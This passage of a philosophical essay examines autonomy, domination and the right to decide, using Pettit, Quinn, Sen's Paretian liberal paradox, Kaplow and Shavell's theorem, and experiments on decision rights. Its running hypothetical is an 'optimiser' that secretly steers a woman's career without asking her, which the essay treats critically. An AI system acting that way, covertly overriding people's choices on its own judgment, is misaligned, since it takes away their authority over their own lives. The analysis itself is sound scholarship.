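So the optimiser can truthfully tell Ruth that her life fits her commitments, but not that she made the decisions. It also has less excuse than the person at the bridge, since it had years to ask her. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Ruth might likewise have agreed to everything the optimiser chose if it had asked her, and still mind that it didn't.

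Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters in itself. It might matter only because people who have a say usually end up with lives that fit them. If so, it would not matter under an optimiser that could guarantee the fit. The dictatorship case is only weak evidence against this view, because every real dictator has governed against many people's deepest commitments, and we may be unable to imagine one who doesn't. The salt case is better evidence, because nobody fears that it will alienate Enoch from himself.

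### The kindly master

Philip Pettit thinks someone can make you unfree without interfering with you. On his republican account, which he traces to ancient Rome, freedom is the absence of domination, and someone dominates you when they have unchecked power to interfere with you. In an interview with Persuasion, he gives the example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that the slave wholly lacks the legally secured independence that the Romans called freedom, however much latitude his master gives him.

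Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. In an invented example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a slave's master will stop him from going to market this year, and a 1 in 100 chance that robbers will stop a citizen who has full legal protection. On Carter and Kramer's approach, the slave is freer to go to market, whereas Pettit would call the citizen free and the slave unfree.

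Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who is so much stronger, faster and cleverer than his neighbours that he could rule them all, but he hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer doesn't think the neighbours are less free because of the giant. They would be less free only if he were likely to come back.

Pettit has replied that this makes freedom too easy to get. If a slave could make interference less likely by flattering his master, he would become freer by grovelling. Carter and Kramer answer that we should look at combinations of actions. A slave who has to grovel before he can go to market isn't free to go to market while keeping his dignity, and real slavery closes off an enormous number of such combinations. This is a good answer about slaves, but Ruth never has to please her optimiser, because she doesn't know she has one. Carter and Kramer can count any options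 that its steering closed off as lost freedom, but not its power to close off others that it will certainly leave open.

Niko Kolodny is sympathetic to republicans but, as Pettit reports, challenges the role they give to this kind of freedom. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that much of what people object to in such cases is inferiority, meaning being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. The slave's complaint is that he has a superior, however well the superior behaves. It isn't obvious that an optimiser could be anyone's superior in this sense. The sea could ruin Ruth's house at any time, but she doesn't rank below it. If a few people owned the optimiser, though, she would have a complaint against them.

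On Pettit's account, an optimiser too strong for anyone to check dominates everyone it could interfere with, however good its character, just as a kindly master still dominates. This holds even if the optimiser can't change its own values and so could never come to want to interfere. A master incapable of cruelty by nature would still be a master, and republicans want the check to come from outside him. They have more reason to be satisfied if the people affected chose the constraint and can enforce it, but then the optimiser isn't too strong to be checked.

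This standard may be too demanding for anyone to meet. Ruth's neighbours could band together and overpower her, and if the police joined in, nobody would stop them. They don't because they don't want to. If power that others choose not to use makes her unfree, then everybody has always been unfree. Republicans can say that an organised master is worse than a crowd that would first have to organise, but the main difference seems to be how likely they are to interfere, which is what Carter and Kramer said mattered.

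Domination also fails to explain what was wrong with arranging Ruth's career. An optimiser that could have arranged her life but never did would dominate her just as much as the one that moved the advertisement. An optimiser that asked her permission before every step, but kept the power to ignore her answer, would respect her decisions and still dominate her. So someone who objects to the arranging as well as to the power behind it needs the right to decide in addition to Pettit's account.

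### Doing and allowing

Defenders of the right to decide usually hold that it forbids the optimiser to steer Ruth into nursing but doesn't require it to save the islanders' homes. They therefore have to show that taking someone's control away is morally different from letting her lose it, though it matters little to the islanders that no optimiser planned their loss. Chappell's discussion of the footbridge shows that he doesn't think concern for autonomy can supply this difference.

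The best reply is Warren Quinn's. In a 1989 paper on doing and allowing, he argued that a person's body and mind are really his only if his say over what others do to them can prevail over other people's greater needs. If the optimiser could redirect Ruth whenever five people stood to gain more than she lost, her life would be a common resource, and her opinion would be one consideration in deciding how to use it. The islanders can have this authority over their own lives too, since everyone can leave everyone else alone at the same time. But if their authority included a claim on Ruth's career, it would override hers.

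On this reply, the asymmetry comes from what it means to have authority over something, not from the value of autonomy as a good, so Chappell may be right that anyone who thinks only of the good won't find the asymmetry. He can still ask why a person's say should protect her from other people and not from trolleys. Darwall would answer that she can make demands of other people but not of a trolley.

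Quinn's argument supports a strong right better than an absolute one. Governments make people pay taxes and sit on juries, yet those people's lives are still recognisably their own. Ruth might keep real authority over her life even if others could occasionally override it to prevent something terrible.

The line between doing and allowing may also be hard to draw for an optimiser. A chess master who silently watches two children play may know who will win, but she hasn't made their moves. Likewise, an optimiser that left all advertisements alone could know what career Ruth will have without having chosen it. But suppose it already runs the local advertising. It has to put the surveying advertisement somewhere, and for each place it knows what job Ruth would end up in. She can't then have a right that it not affect her career. At most, she could have a right that it place the advertisement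 on ordinary grounds, such as who is likely to be interested, and not in order to decide her career.

### When the right gives way

Few people would agree with Feinberg that the right holds no matter how much overriding it would benefit the person. Nozick left open whether his constraints hold even when violating them would prevent a catastrophe. Enoch thinks there are reasons both to save the conscious Christian Scientist's life and to respect her refusal, and that their relative weight may depend on the context.

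How much must be at stake to justify overriding someone presumably depends on the decision. A daughter might be justified in withholding the salt from a father who would otherwise have a heart attack at the table. No benefit to a person who refuses sex is enough to justify overriding the refusal. Career choices are somewhere in between. We also override people more readily when we can't ask them, which is why the person who intervened at the bridge seems to have done nothing wrong. A very capable optimiser will rarely be in that position, because it can foresee that it will need to ask and send an interpreter to the bridge in advance.

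One could let the optimiser override Ruth's choice of career only if this would raise her welfare by more than a fixed amount, say 50. Suppose her welfare would be 80 if she chose for herself. An optimiser that could raise it to 100 would have to leave the choice to her, but a later model that could raise it to 140 would be allowed to override her. It is odd that Ruth should lose her right to decide because of a technical advance that changed nothing about her.

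The threshold could instead depend on how badly Ruth's life would go if the optimiser left her alone. Perhaps it may override her only to stop her welfare from falling below 10. Then it may not override her if her welfare would otherwise be 80, however much more it could offer, but it may if she is about to ruin herself. This fits the way people distinguish rescuing someone from improving her. The optimiser must still let Ruth turn down an enormously better life for a silly reason, though it can describe that life to her as often as she is willing to listen.

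Other people's needs can justify more interference with a person's choices than her own good can, because she can waive her own interests but not theirs. In an epidemic, many people would accept a law that sent trained nurses where patients were dying. Five islanders having to eat at set times is not a comparable emergency, but the optimiser that adds up units of autonomy treats the two cases as differing only in size.

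Even when overriding Ruth is justified, the optimiser may owe her an explanation. The person who held you back at the bridge should explain why as soon as the interpreter arrives. If autonomy mattered only for its effects, the explanation would be worth giving only if it did some good. On the view that the decision was yours, he owes it to you even if it does no good, and Ruth's optimiser should not have made her wait until she was ninety for hers.

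## What formal welfare economics says about giving autonomy its own weight

People who treat autonomy as a separate good, and some defenders of rights, think something besides welfare affects which outcome is better. Welfare economists have proved that this view can conflict with the Pareto principle, on which one outcome is better than another if everyone is better off in it. The principle is hard to give up because it applies when nobody loses, so we don't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

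### A bonus for autonomy

Suppose an optimiser can either leave Ruth and Tom alone or arrange their lives, and nobody else is affected. Each of them has a welfare of 10 either way. The optimiser scores an outcome by adding up their welfare, then adds 1 if they run their own lives. Leaving them alone scores 21 and arranging their lives scores 20.

Now suppose the arranged lives also come with a better dentist, worth 0.1 to each person. Each then has a welfare of 10.1 if the optimiser arranges their lives, so that outcome scores 20.2. Both are better off than if they were left alone, but the optimiser still ranks the outcome lower, which violates the Pareto principle.

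The same thing happens with other numbers and other formulas, as Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved. Their theorem is about methods that give a score to every complete description of the world. It assumes that the score depends on something besides people's utilities, and that it is continuous in some good that everyone wants, such as money. Continuity here means that a small enough change in how much money people have will change the score by as little as we like. The proof is short:

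1. Since the score depends on something besides utility, there are two outcomes, A and B, in which everyone has the same utility but A scores higher.
2. Give everyone in B a little more money and call the result B+. Everyone is better off in B+ than in B, and therefore better off than in A.
3. If the amount of money is small enough, continuity keeps the score of B+ close to the score of B, and so below the score of A.
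4. The method therefore ranks A above B+, although everyone is better off in B+.

A smaller bonus makes the violations smaller but doesn't remove them. With a bonus of 1, the optimiser violates the principle whenever arranging Ruth and Tom's lives would give them equal gains of less than 0.5 each. With a bonus of 0.01, it does so whenever the gains are less than 0.005 each.

Kaplow and Shavell used the theorem against many views, including the views that punishment should fit the crime and that policy should focus on people's capabilities rather than their utilities. It applies equally to the view that autonomy is a separate good. It doesn't count against valuing autonomy as a means to welfare or as a part of it, because the 10s already include whatever autonomy contributes to Ruth's and Tom's welfare. Someone who defends the right to decide can also accept the theorem and agree that the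 arranged outcome is better, while denying that the optimiser may bring it about.

People who think autonomy is a separate good may not be very surprised by the theorem. They already believed that Ruth's chosen life could be the better outcome even if it gave her slightly less welfare, and if Ruth were the only person in the world, that belief would itself violate the Pareto principle. The theorem shows that they can't avoid violating the principle by making the weight tiny or choosing another continuous formula. Kaplow and Shavell think this should trouble them, because when we violate the principle "everyone is worse off, including any person of possible concern". If we protect autonomy for Ruth's and Tom's sake, it is odd to insist on it when both would do better without it.

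### What "better off" covers

Kaplow and Shavell state their result in terms of what people prefer, but people can prefer an outcome in which their own welfare is lower, as Marta did when she gave up selling boats so she could clean up the estuary. We therefore need to know whether the numbers measure people's preferences or their welfare.

Suppose they measure only how well Ruth's and Tom's own lives go. Both might prefer to run their own lives even if doing so lowered their welfare by 0.1. An optimiser that left them alone would then rank an outcome with less welfare above one with more. But it would also give both of them what they want, so neither could complain that it had sacrificed them to a principle.

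Suppose instead that the numbers cover everything Ruth and Tom care about, including any wish to run their own lives. Then both still prefer the arranged lives and the dentist after taking that wish into account. An optimiser that left them alone would be forcing autonomy on them against their wishes, which is much harder to defend. This is a problem for Hurka, who values Tom's agency whether or not Tom does, but not for Chappell, who would defer to both of them.

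In *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, Baujard (2022) distinguishes an ethical version of welfarism, which rests on a theory of well-being, from a technical version, in which utility is whatever the economist's measure contains. The theorem is technical in this sense because it holds no matter what utility measures. But how bad a violation is depends on what utility measures.

Sen describes a case in which violating the Pareto principle looks more attractive. A government could tax a rich man to help a poor man, or it could let the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man would enjoy. Suppose each man has the same utility either way. A welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good, and most people would rather violate the Pareto principle than do that. But violating it here would mean still judging the tax better after we add a little money to the torture outcome,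 enough that both men prefer it. The rich man would then rather be tortured than pay the tax, and if he really would, it is less obvious that the tax is better. We probably find the original case horrible because we imagine a victim who would pay almost anything to make the torture stop.

### Giving the Pareto principle priority

Some methods give autonomy a role without violating the principle. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argues that Kaplow and Shavell's result depends on assumptions that their opponents can reject.

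Continuity is the easiest to reject. An optimiser could compare welfare first and consider autonomy only to break ties. It would leave Ruth and Tom alone if each had a welfare of 10 either way, but arrange their lives if that gave them 10.1. This never violates the Pareto principle, but it means that any gain in welfare, even from a slightly better dentist, outweighs any amount of autonomy.

Chang's own proposal protects autonomy more than using it only as a tiebreaker does. He thinks a theory of fairness can contain several principles, as long as the Pareto principle takes priority when it applies. Suppose the optimiser could arrange things mainly for Tom, raising his welfare to 12 and lowering Ruth's to 8.5. Total welfare would rise to 20.5, so an optimiser that used autonomy only as a tiebreaker would go ahead. But the Pareto principle doesn't apply, because Ruth would be worse off, so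 a theory like Chang's can protect her.

It would be natural to tell the optimiser to follow the Pareto principle where it applies and the scores everywhere else. Unfortunately, this goes in a circle:

| Outcome | Ruth | Tom | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| Arranged mainly for Tom | 8.5 | 12 | 0 | 20.5 |
| Arranged for both | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 20.2 |

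On the scores, leaving both people alone ranks above arranging things for Tom, which ranks above arranging things for both. But arranging things for both ranks above leaving them alone, because it makes both better off.

Chang avoids the circle by first finding the fairest available outcome and then ranking the others relative to it. If we use the scores as the measure of fairness, the fairest outcome is leaving Ruth and Tom alone. Arranging things for both ranks above it, since both prefer that, and arranging things mainly for Tom ranks below it. But if the optimiser can't leave them alone, the fairest remaining outcome is the one arranged mainly for Tom, which now ranks first. So the order of the two arranged outcomes depends on whether leaving them alone is possible.

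This breaks a condition called independence, and Kaplow and Shavell think breaking it is absurd. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replies that it makes sense if people have claims they can give up. As long as Ruth can insist on being left alone, she has something to bargain with, so it isn't strange for the right outcome to change when she loses that claim.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on the theorem, accept it for a single society in which each person has one fixed utility function. According to Kaplow and Shavell's (2004) reply, they object that social choice theorists also take welfarism to require the same method whatever people's utility functions are. Suppose an optimiser maximises total welfare on one island and the welfare of the worst-off person on another, because the islands have different religions. It considers only welfare within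 each island, but religion determines which method it uses. Ruling this out requires further assumptions, such as independence.

Kaplow and Shavell agree but say it doesn't matter for their purposes, and they seem to be right where autonomy is concerned. Someone who thinks Ruth's chosen life is better than her arranged one is comparing two outcomes in the same society. Their concern would remain even if the optimiser used a different formula in another society.

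### Two readers and one book

Three decades earlier, Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, had found a conflict between the Pareto principle and even a very small amount of personal liberty. Two men, Prude and Lewd, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to.

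| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal thinks that each man should decide whether he himself reads the book. Sen turns this into a claim about which outcomes are better:

1. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. He wants to read it, so his reading it is better than nobody reading it.
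2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. He doesn't want to, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others. An optimiser that always moved to a better outcome would take the book from Lewd and give it to Prude, then take it away from Prude, then hand it back to Lewd, and so on for ever.

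Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can avoid this conflict if it must work for all possible preferences, respect the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the minimal liberty of each deciding the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since shown that the conflict can arise even if each person understands and describes the options in their own way.

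A welfarist escapes the paradox by not letting any individual decide the ranking. But if welfare is getting what one wants, she must also say that Lewd reading the book is worse than Prude reading it, since both men prefer that Prude read it. Most liberals would think the obvious solution is for Lewd to read it.

*The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that Pettit's republican conception of freedom as non-domination has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's liberty, and so conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way. It also argues that republicans can't easily avoid this conflict by assuming that people don't have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's, and that they in any case don't want anyone's freedom to depend on what other people happen to prefer.

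### Limiting the Pareto principle or waiving the right

Sen gave up the Pareto principle as a universal rule, although he conceded that there is something central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. Here there is a reason to discount the preference the two men share. Prude wants to read the book only to keep it from Lewd, and Lewd wants Prude to read it because he enjoys the thought of corrupting him. Chappell's rule, which gives no weight to other people's wishes about a person's life, would exclude both motives. That leaves only Lewd's wish to read the book and Prude's wish not to, so Lewd reads it.

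The drawback is that both men want to make a deal. An optimiser that stopped them would protect each man's freedom to choose what he reads by overruling a choice they both made.

Chang would let Prude and Lewd make this agreement. If Prude can waive his right not to read the book, he can offer to read it on condition that Lewd doesn't. Someone quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) assumes that the two will agree to this. Prude has a reason to agree only if Lewd would otherwise read the book. If it were in a language Lewd couldn't read or learn, Prude would keep his right and nobody would read it. Here again the ranking of two outcomes depends on whether a third is possible, but this time that seems natural, since people often accept a job only because the alternatives are worse.

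The deal would be awkward to enforce. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather not read it, so Lewd might have to sit with him to make sure he does. The men may well decide that this isn't worth the trouble.

It also matters whether they actually make the deal. Chang ranks Prude reading the book above nobody reading it if Prude *would* agree to it. An optimiser following his rule might therefore work out the terms and deliver the book to Prude. That may be fine if we only want a ranking of outcomes. But Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation but doesn't satisfy the concern for sovereignty, and here Prude has had no actual say. Someone who shares that concern would want the optimiser to introduce the two men and let them negotiate.

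### Rights as moves in a game

The other response is to treat a right as a permission to make certain moves, rather than as a ranking of outcomes. This approach has something in common with Nozick's constraints. A *game form* lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not anyone's preferences.

A type of case that the philosopher Allan Gibbard discovered in 1974 shows the advantage. Ruth and Tom each own a white jacket and a blue one. Ruth wants to match Tom, and Tom wants to be different. Both start in white. If two outcomes differ only in one person's jacket, suppose that person's right means their preference settles which outcome is better. Then it is better for Tom to change to blue, then for Ruth to change to blue, then for Tom to change back to white, and then for Ruth to change back too. Both are in white again, so the rights produce a circle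 even without the Pareto principle. The case is simple as a game form, because each of them may wear either jacket and neither has a right to match or not to match.

If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, Prude would rather not read his and Lewd would rather read his, whatever the other does. So only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did. The game form removes the circle because it doesn't rank outcomes, but the men still get a result that both like less than another. A liberal can reply that everyone may prefer to live under rules that let people choose their own books, even if those rules occasionally lead to a result like this. The rules could also let people sign contracts, and then the men could still make their deal.

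Game forms are less helpful against an optimiser that moves last. Ruth can answer the first advertisement or ignore it, but because the optimiser has the second one ready, she becomes a surveyor either way. She still has all her moves, but the optimiser has chosen its own so that hers make no difference. To protect her, the rules would have to limit what the optimiser may do in response to her. Deciding what those limits should be takes a moral argument that the theory of game forms doesn't provide, such as Quinn's claim that Ruth's life isn't really hers unless her say can prevail.

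### Counting options

Someone who thinks freedom has value of its own needs a way to compare how much of it different outcomes contain. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered three axioms for comparing sets of options:

- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
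- If we add the same new option to two sets, the comparison between them stays the same.

Each axiom looks harmless. Together they imply that one set offers more freedom than another if and only if it contains more options.

To see why, suppose Ruth can choose between surveying and nursing in one case, and between counting pebbles on the east beach and on the west beach in another. By the first axiom, surveying alone offers as much freedom as the east beach alone. Adding nursing to both keeps them equal, so a choice between surveying and nursing offers as much freedom as one between the east beach and nursing. Nursing alone also offers as much freedom as the west beach alone. Adding the east beach to both keeps them equal too, so a choice between the east beach and nursing offers as much freedom as one between the two beaches. The two beaches therefore offer Ruth as much freedom as surveying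 and nursing.

A third beach makes the problem worse, because the axioms imply that Ruth is freer with three beaches than with two careers. By the second axiom, the east and west beaches together offer more freedom than the west beach alone. Adding the north beach to both sets preserves that ranking, so all three beaches offer more freedom than the west and north beaches. Those two beaches offer as much freedom as surveying and nursing, since any two pairs of options offer equal freedom.

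Pattanaik and Xu call this way of measuring freedom naive, and anyone who agrees has to reject at least one of the axioms. The third is a reasonable one to reject. Suppose Ruth has only one way to get to work, either a ferry or a red bus. She has no choice in either case. Adding a blue bus gives her a real choice if she had the ferry, but hardly any if she had the red bus. One could also reject the second axiom, because the additional option might be something no one would ever pick.

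*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys several attempts to do better. One rule counts an option only if some reasonable person would think it the best in its set. If reasonable people could disagree about which beach is nicest, all three beaches count and still beat the two careers by three to two. A stricter rule also ignores an option if every reasonable person would find something better in the other set. Assuming that everyone reasonable prefers surveying or nursing to counting pebbles, none of the beaches counts and the careers win by two to nothing.

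The stricter rule gives the right answer here because we decided that reasonable people don't want to count pebbles. Another approach gives each option a numerical weight and adds up the weights, but somebody has to choose them. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule based on how similar the options are. Lahiri's *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2001) gives a set of axioms for that rule. The rule would help with the buses if we can say which differences between them matter.

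Using the person's own preferences is not straightforward either. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion of supplementing a measure of freedom with information about preferences, and finds that the combined ranking is guaranteed to be consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) only if those preferences already agree with the measure of freedom. So we can't simply add preferences to the count for someone like Tom, who would often rather have fewer options.

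The theorem leaves room for measures of freedom that don't depend on how good the options are. Carter's measure uses the physical dimensions of actions instead, and someone who accepts it can reject the third axiom. But his measure also needs more than a bare list of options. An optimiser that maximised the number of Ruth's options could close the nursing college and offer her forty new brands of toothpaste. A designer who wanted the optimiser to increase her empowerment, roughly her power to affect what happens, would have to rule this out.

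This problem is less serious for Wall, since he already judges options by how worthwhile they are and how well they suit the person. A defender of the right to decide may not need to measure freedom at all. Ruth can object to someone else choosing her career without working out how many careers were open to her. She cares about who closed an option, and as Barberà and colleagues point out, a set of options doesn't include that information. Ruth's set is the same whether surveying in Antarctica is missing because the programme ran out of money or because the optimiser persuaded its director not to take her.

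## Experiments on whether people value control for its own sake

Welfare economists usually take people's preferences as given, so their theorems don't show whether people want to make their own choices when someone else would choose better. Varelius suspected that people don't want to once they stop doubting that the other person would choose better. Economists and psychologists have tested this by measuring how much money people will give up to keep control of a decision.

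Suppose a careers service offers to pick Ruth's job and she refuses. She may think she would pick a better one, she may enjoy looking, or she may suspect that the service takes a commission from firms. None of these reasons shows that she values the decision apart from what it brings her. To measure that value, an experimenter has to find out what Ruth expects to get if she decides and if the service does, and then see whether she still wants to decide when she expects to get less by doing so.

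### Pricing a decision separately from its payoff

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run mainly with students in Zurich. A decision right is the authority to make a choice, as distinct from the payoff the choice yields. In each game, one player (the principal) starts with the right to run a project and may pass that right to another player (the agent).

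Suppose Ruth is the principal. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions of it and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance of success. In one of the ten games, success pays Ruth 220 points under the version she prefers and 190 under the version the agent prefers, and failure pays her 100. Whoever runs the project also pays for the effort, and an effort of 60 costs 36 points.

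Ruth names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent run the project, without knowing what effort he has committed to. If his effort is at least that high, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. Her best policy is to name the effort at which she would be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. A higher minimum might leave her running a project she would rather have handed over, and a lower one might give it to an agent who puts in too little effort. This holds whatever effort she expects from him, so distrust gives her no reason to raise the minimum.

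If Ruth cared only about her average winnings and made the decision herself, she would choose an effort of 60. This would give her 184 points with a 60 per cent chance and 64 otherwise, an average of 136. An agent who chose his own favourite version and an effort of 40 would also give her 136 on average, so she should name 40 as her minimum. If she instead names 60, an agent who just met that minimum would give her 154 on average. If she is indifferent between 136 points with the decision and 154 without it, the decision itself seems to be worth 18 points to her.

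But Ruth may have chosen as she did because she dislikes risk or cares how much the agent earns, so Bartling and colleagues added a second stage. They turned each principal's choices in each game into two lotteries. The *control lottery* had the chances and payoffs she would face if she ran the project, and the *delegation lottery* had those she would face if the agent exactly met her minimum and chose his favourite version. They showed her all twenty lotteries in random order, without telling her where they came from. For each one, they asked for the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. The computer then drew a payment at random. She received it if it was at least as large as the amount she had named, and otherwise she played the lottery, so she could not gain by naming a false amount. Each lottery also paid another participant, as the games did.

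In the game, Ruth's minimum showed that keeping the decision and giving it up were worth the same to her. So if the decision has a value of its own,

value of the control lottery + value of having the decision = value of the delegation lottery.

Her attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings affect both her choices in the game and the prices she puts on the lotteries, so the difference between the two prices is what she would need as compensation for losing the decision. That amount may include a dislike of being subject to the agent's decisions as well as a liking for making her own, and the design can't separate these.

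On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 per cent more than the control lotteries. The right to decide had a positive value for 83 per cent of them and a negative value for 16 per cent. Its average value was positive in all ten games and roughly doubled in points when the stakes doubled. The gap between the lotteries falls to 7.1 per cent if we compare their average payoffs, ignoring the principals' attitudes to risk.

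The principals don't seem to have thought they would be luckier if they were in charge. When Bartling and colleagues tested this by letting them pay to roll the dice that settled their payoffs, instead of having the experimenter do it, 91 per cent would pay nothing.

The principals in Zurich valued having the decision for its own sake more when their interests were closer to the agent's. People have more to lose by delegating to someone who disagrees with them, but that is a reason to want control for its results, and the design removes such reasons from the measured value. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable making decisions that are also good for someone else. Ruth might therefore value making her own decisions even if an optimiser wants for her what she wants for herself.

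Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in another paper called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and got almost the same result, 17.0 per cent. They also had thirty pairs of people play as principals, with each pair agreeing on its decisions by online chat. They expected pairs to care less about control, because teams in other experiments usually behave more like textbook money-maximisers. The average for pairs was 17.6 per cent, but it hid a large difference:

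| Principals | Average value of having the decision |
| --- | --- |
| Individuals | 17.0% |
| 21 pairs in which nobody felt excluded or gave up | 8.6% |
| 9 pairs in which somebody did | 38.7% |

If talking things over with an agreeable partner halves the value people put on control, some of that value may be a mistake that discussion corrects. But nine pairs is a small number, and Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs by their answers to questions asked after the experiment. People who care a lot about control may be harder to agree with, so their attachment to control may have caused the conflict.

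### Paying to rely on oneself

Other researchers have used simpler designs, in which people state their beliefs and the experimenters check whether they act on them. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a quiz. Each participant first glanced at her own questions and a partner's, and estimated how likely each of them was to answer correctly. She then chose, for example, between $20 if she got one of her questions right and $20 if her partner got one of his right. A participant who bets on herself after giving herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner 70 per cent gives up $2 on average, by her own estimate.

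If the participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions, given their beliefs about their chances. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and on average were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from these bets. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because it would already have raised their estimates of their own chances, which were used to calculate the 56.4 per cent.

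The average doesn't describe most participants, though. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens and colleagues (2012) reported that the most common policy was to bet on whoever seemed more likely to be right. Just over a quarter would pay to bet on themselves, and some would pay to avoid it. These figures may be too low, because participants had their own estimates in front of them when they chose, and ignoring them would have looked silly. A separate group who gave no estimates bet on themselves more often.

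Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found a much stronger preference for control. They asked people to pick the better of two coloured shapes. In some rounds a correct pick won £10, and in others a wrong pick lost £10. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 rounds, participants could hand each choice to an adviser whose success rate and fee they could see. In rounds where a correct pick won £10, a free adviser who was right 80 per cent of the time was worth £8 on average, compared with £5 for guessing.

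Participants would have maximised their money by delegating in half the rounds, but the 50 people in the analysis delegated in about 29 per cent. They chose for themselves almost half the time when delegating was the better choice, and delegated only about 5 per cent of the time when it was the worse one. In the winning rounds, an adviser had to be worth £8.15 on average before people were indifferent between using it and choosing for themselves.

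Overconfidence explains some of this, since participants thought they picked the right shape about 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for overconfidence, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put the value of choosing at £2.50 in the winning rounds and £3.53 in the losing rounds. Participants also judged fairly accurately how often they had made the better choice about whether to delegate, which suggests many of them knew they were giving up money.

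People may also keep a choice because they are curious about what will happen. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, in *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, controlled for this by having participants learn the odds through practice beforehand. In each round, participants could either choose between two pictures or take one that the computer selected. In some rounds, the computer's picture always paid, but only one of the two they could choose between did, and the other never paid. Choosing in these rounds taught them little and could not earn them more, and they would lose money if they picked the wrong picture by mistake. They still opted to choose 66 per cent of the time, and occasionally picked the picture that never paid.

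In a further experiment, Munuera and colleagues made the computer's picture better than any that people could choose for themselves. On average, people became indifferent between choosing for themselves and taking the computer's picture when the computer's picture was about 17 per cent more likely to pay.

### When it doesn't matter what is chosen

The equal-welfare version of Ruth's case raises the question of whether it matters who chooses when nothing else is at stake for her. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, came close to this situation in online experiments with 1,422 people. They first adjusted the prize in one of two gambles until a participant seemed to value both equally, then measured how much she would pay to choose between them herself instead of having another person choose for her.

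Of the participants, 53.8 per cent would pay something to choose, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing, and 27.1 per cent would pay *not* to choose. On average, the value of choosing was 5.2 per cent of the value people expected from the whole decision. The average was almost the same, at 5.3 per cent, among the half of the sample whose earlier choices had been very consistent, which allowed Freundt and colleagues to match the gambles well for them. This suggests that the result did not arise because the gambles were unequal for some people, who then paid to get the better one.

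More than a quarter of these participants would pay to avoid making even a trivial choice, so there evidently are people like Tom, who lets his sister pick his flats.

When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average amount people would pay to choose fell by half, though 46.7 per cent would still pay something. So they seem to have disliked, in part, having another person make the choice. This fits Darwall and Pettit's view that autonomy is a matter of how people treat each other.

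Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, reached a different conclusion. They ran Bartling and colleagues' experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. In one version the agent was a person. In another, a computer program made the agent's decisions, and a person who decided nothing received the agent's payoffs. In the last, there was only the program. They distinguished three reasons for wanting control:

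- *Independence* is not having another person's decisions affect you. If people want this, control should be worth less to them when a program takes the person's place as decider.
- *Power* is affecting what happens to someone else. If people want this, control should be worth less when nobody else has anything at stake.
- *Self-reliance* is carrying out your own decision, which people might want even if no one else is involved.

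The value of having the decision, worked out from their estimates, was as follows:

| If the principal delegates | France (points) | Japan (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person decides | 41 | 19 |
| A program decides for a person | 42 | 31 |
| A program decides and nobody else is affected | 37 | 41 |

The French principals valued control about equally regardless of who the agent was. The Japanese principals valued it about twice as much when there was only a program as when a person decided, and that difference is statistically significant. It is made up of two smaller differences, which measure independence and power, and the evidence for those is weaker. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that only self-reliance, of the three motives, has clear support. They also mention an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, in which independence mattered and power did not.

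The evidence on independence is therefore divided, and each group in France and Japan had only 41 to 58 principals. If Ferreira and colleagues are right, people would object to an optimiser making their decisions even though it isn't a person. But their program set its effort at random, unlike an optimiser, and people may feel differently about losing a decision to something that understands it.

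### When people let go

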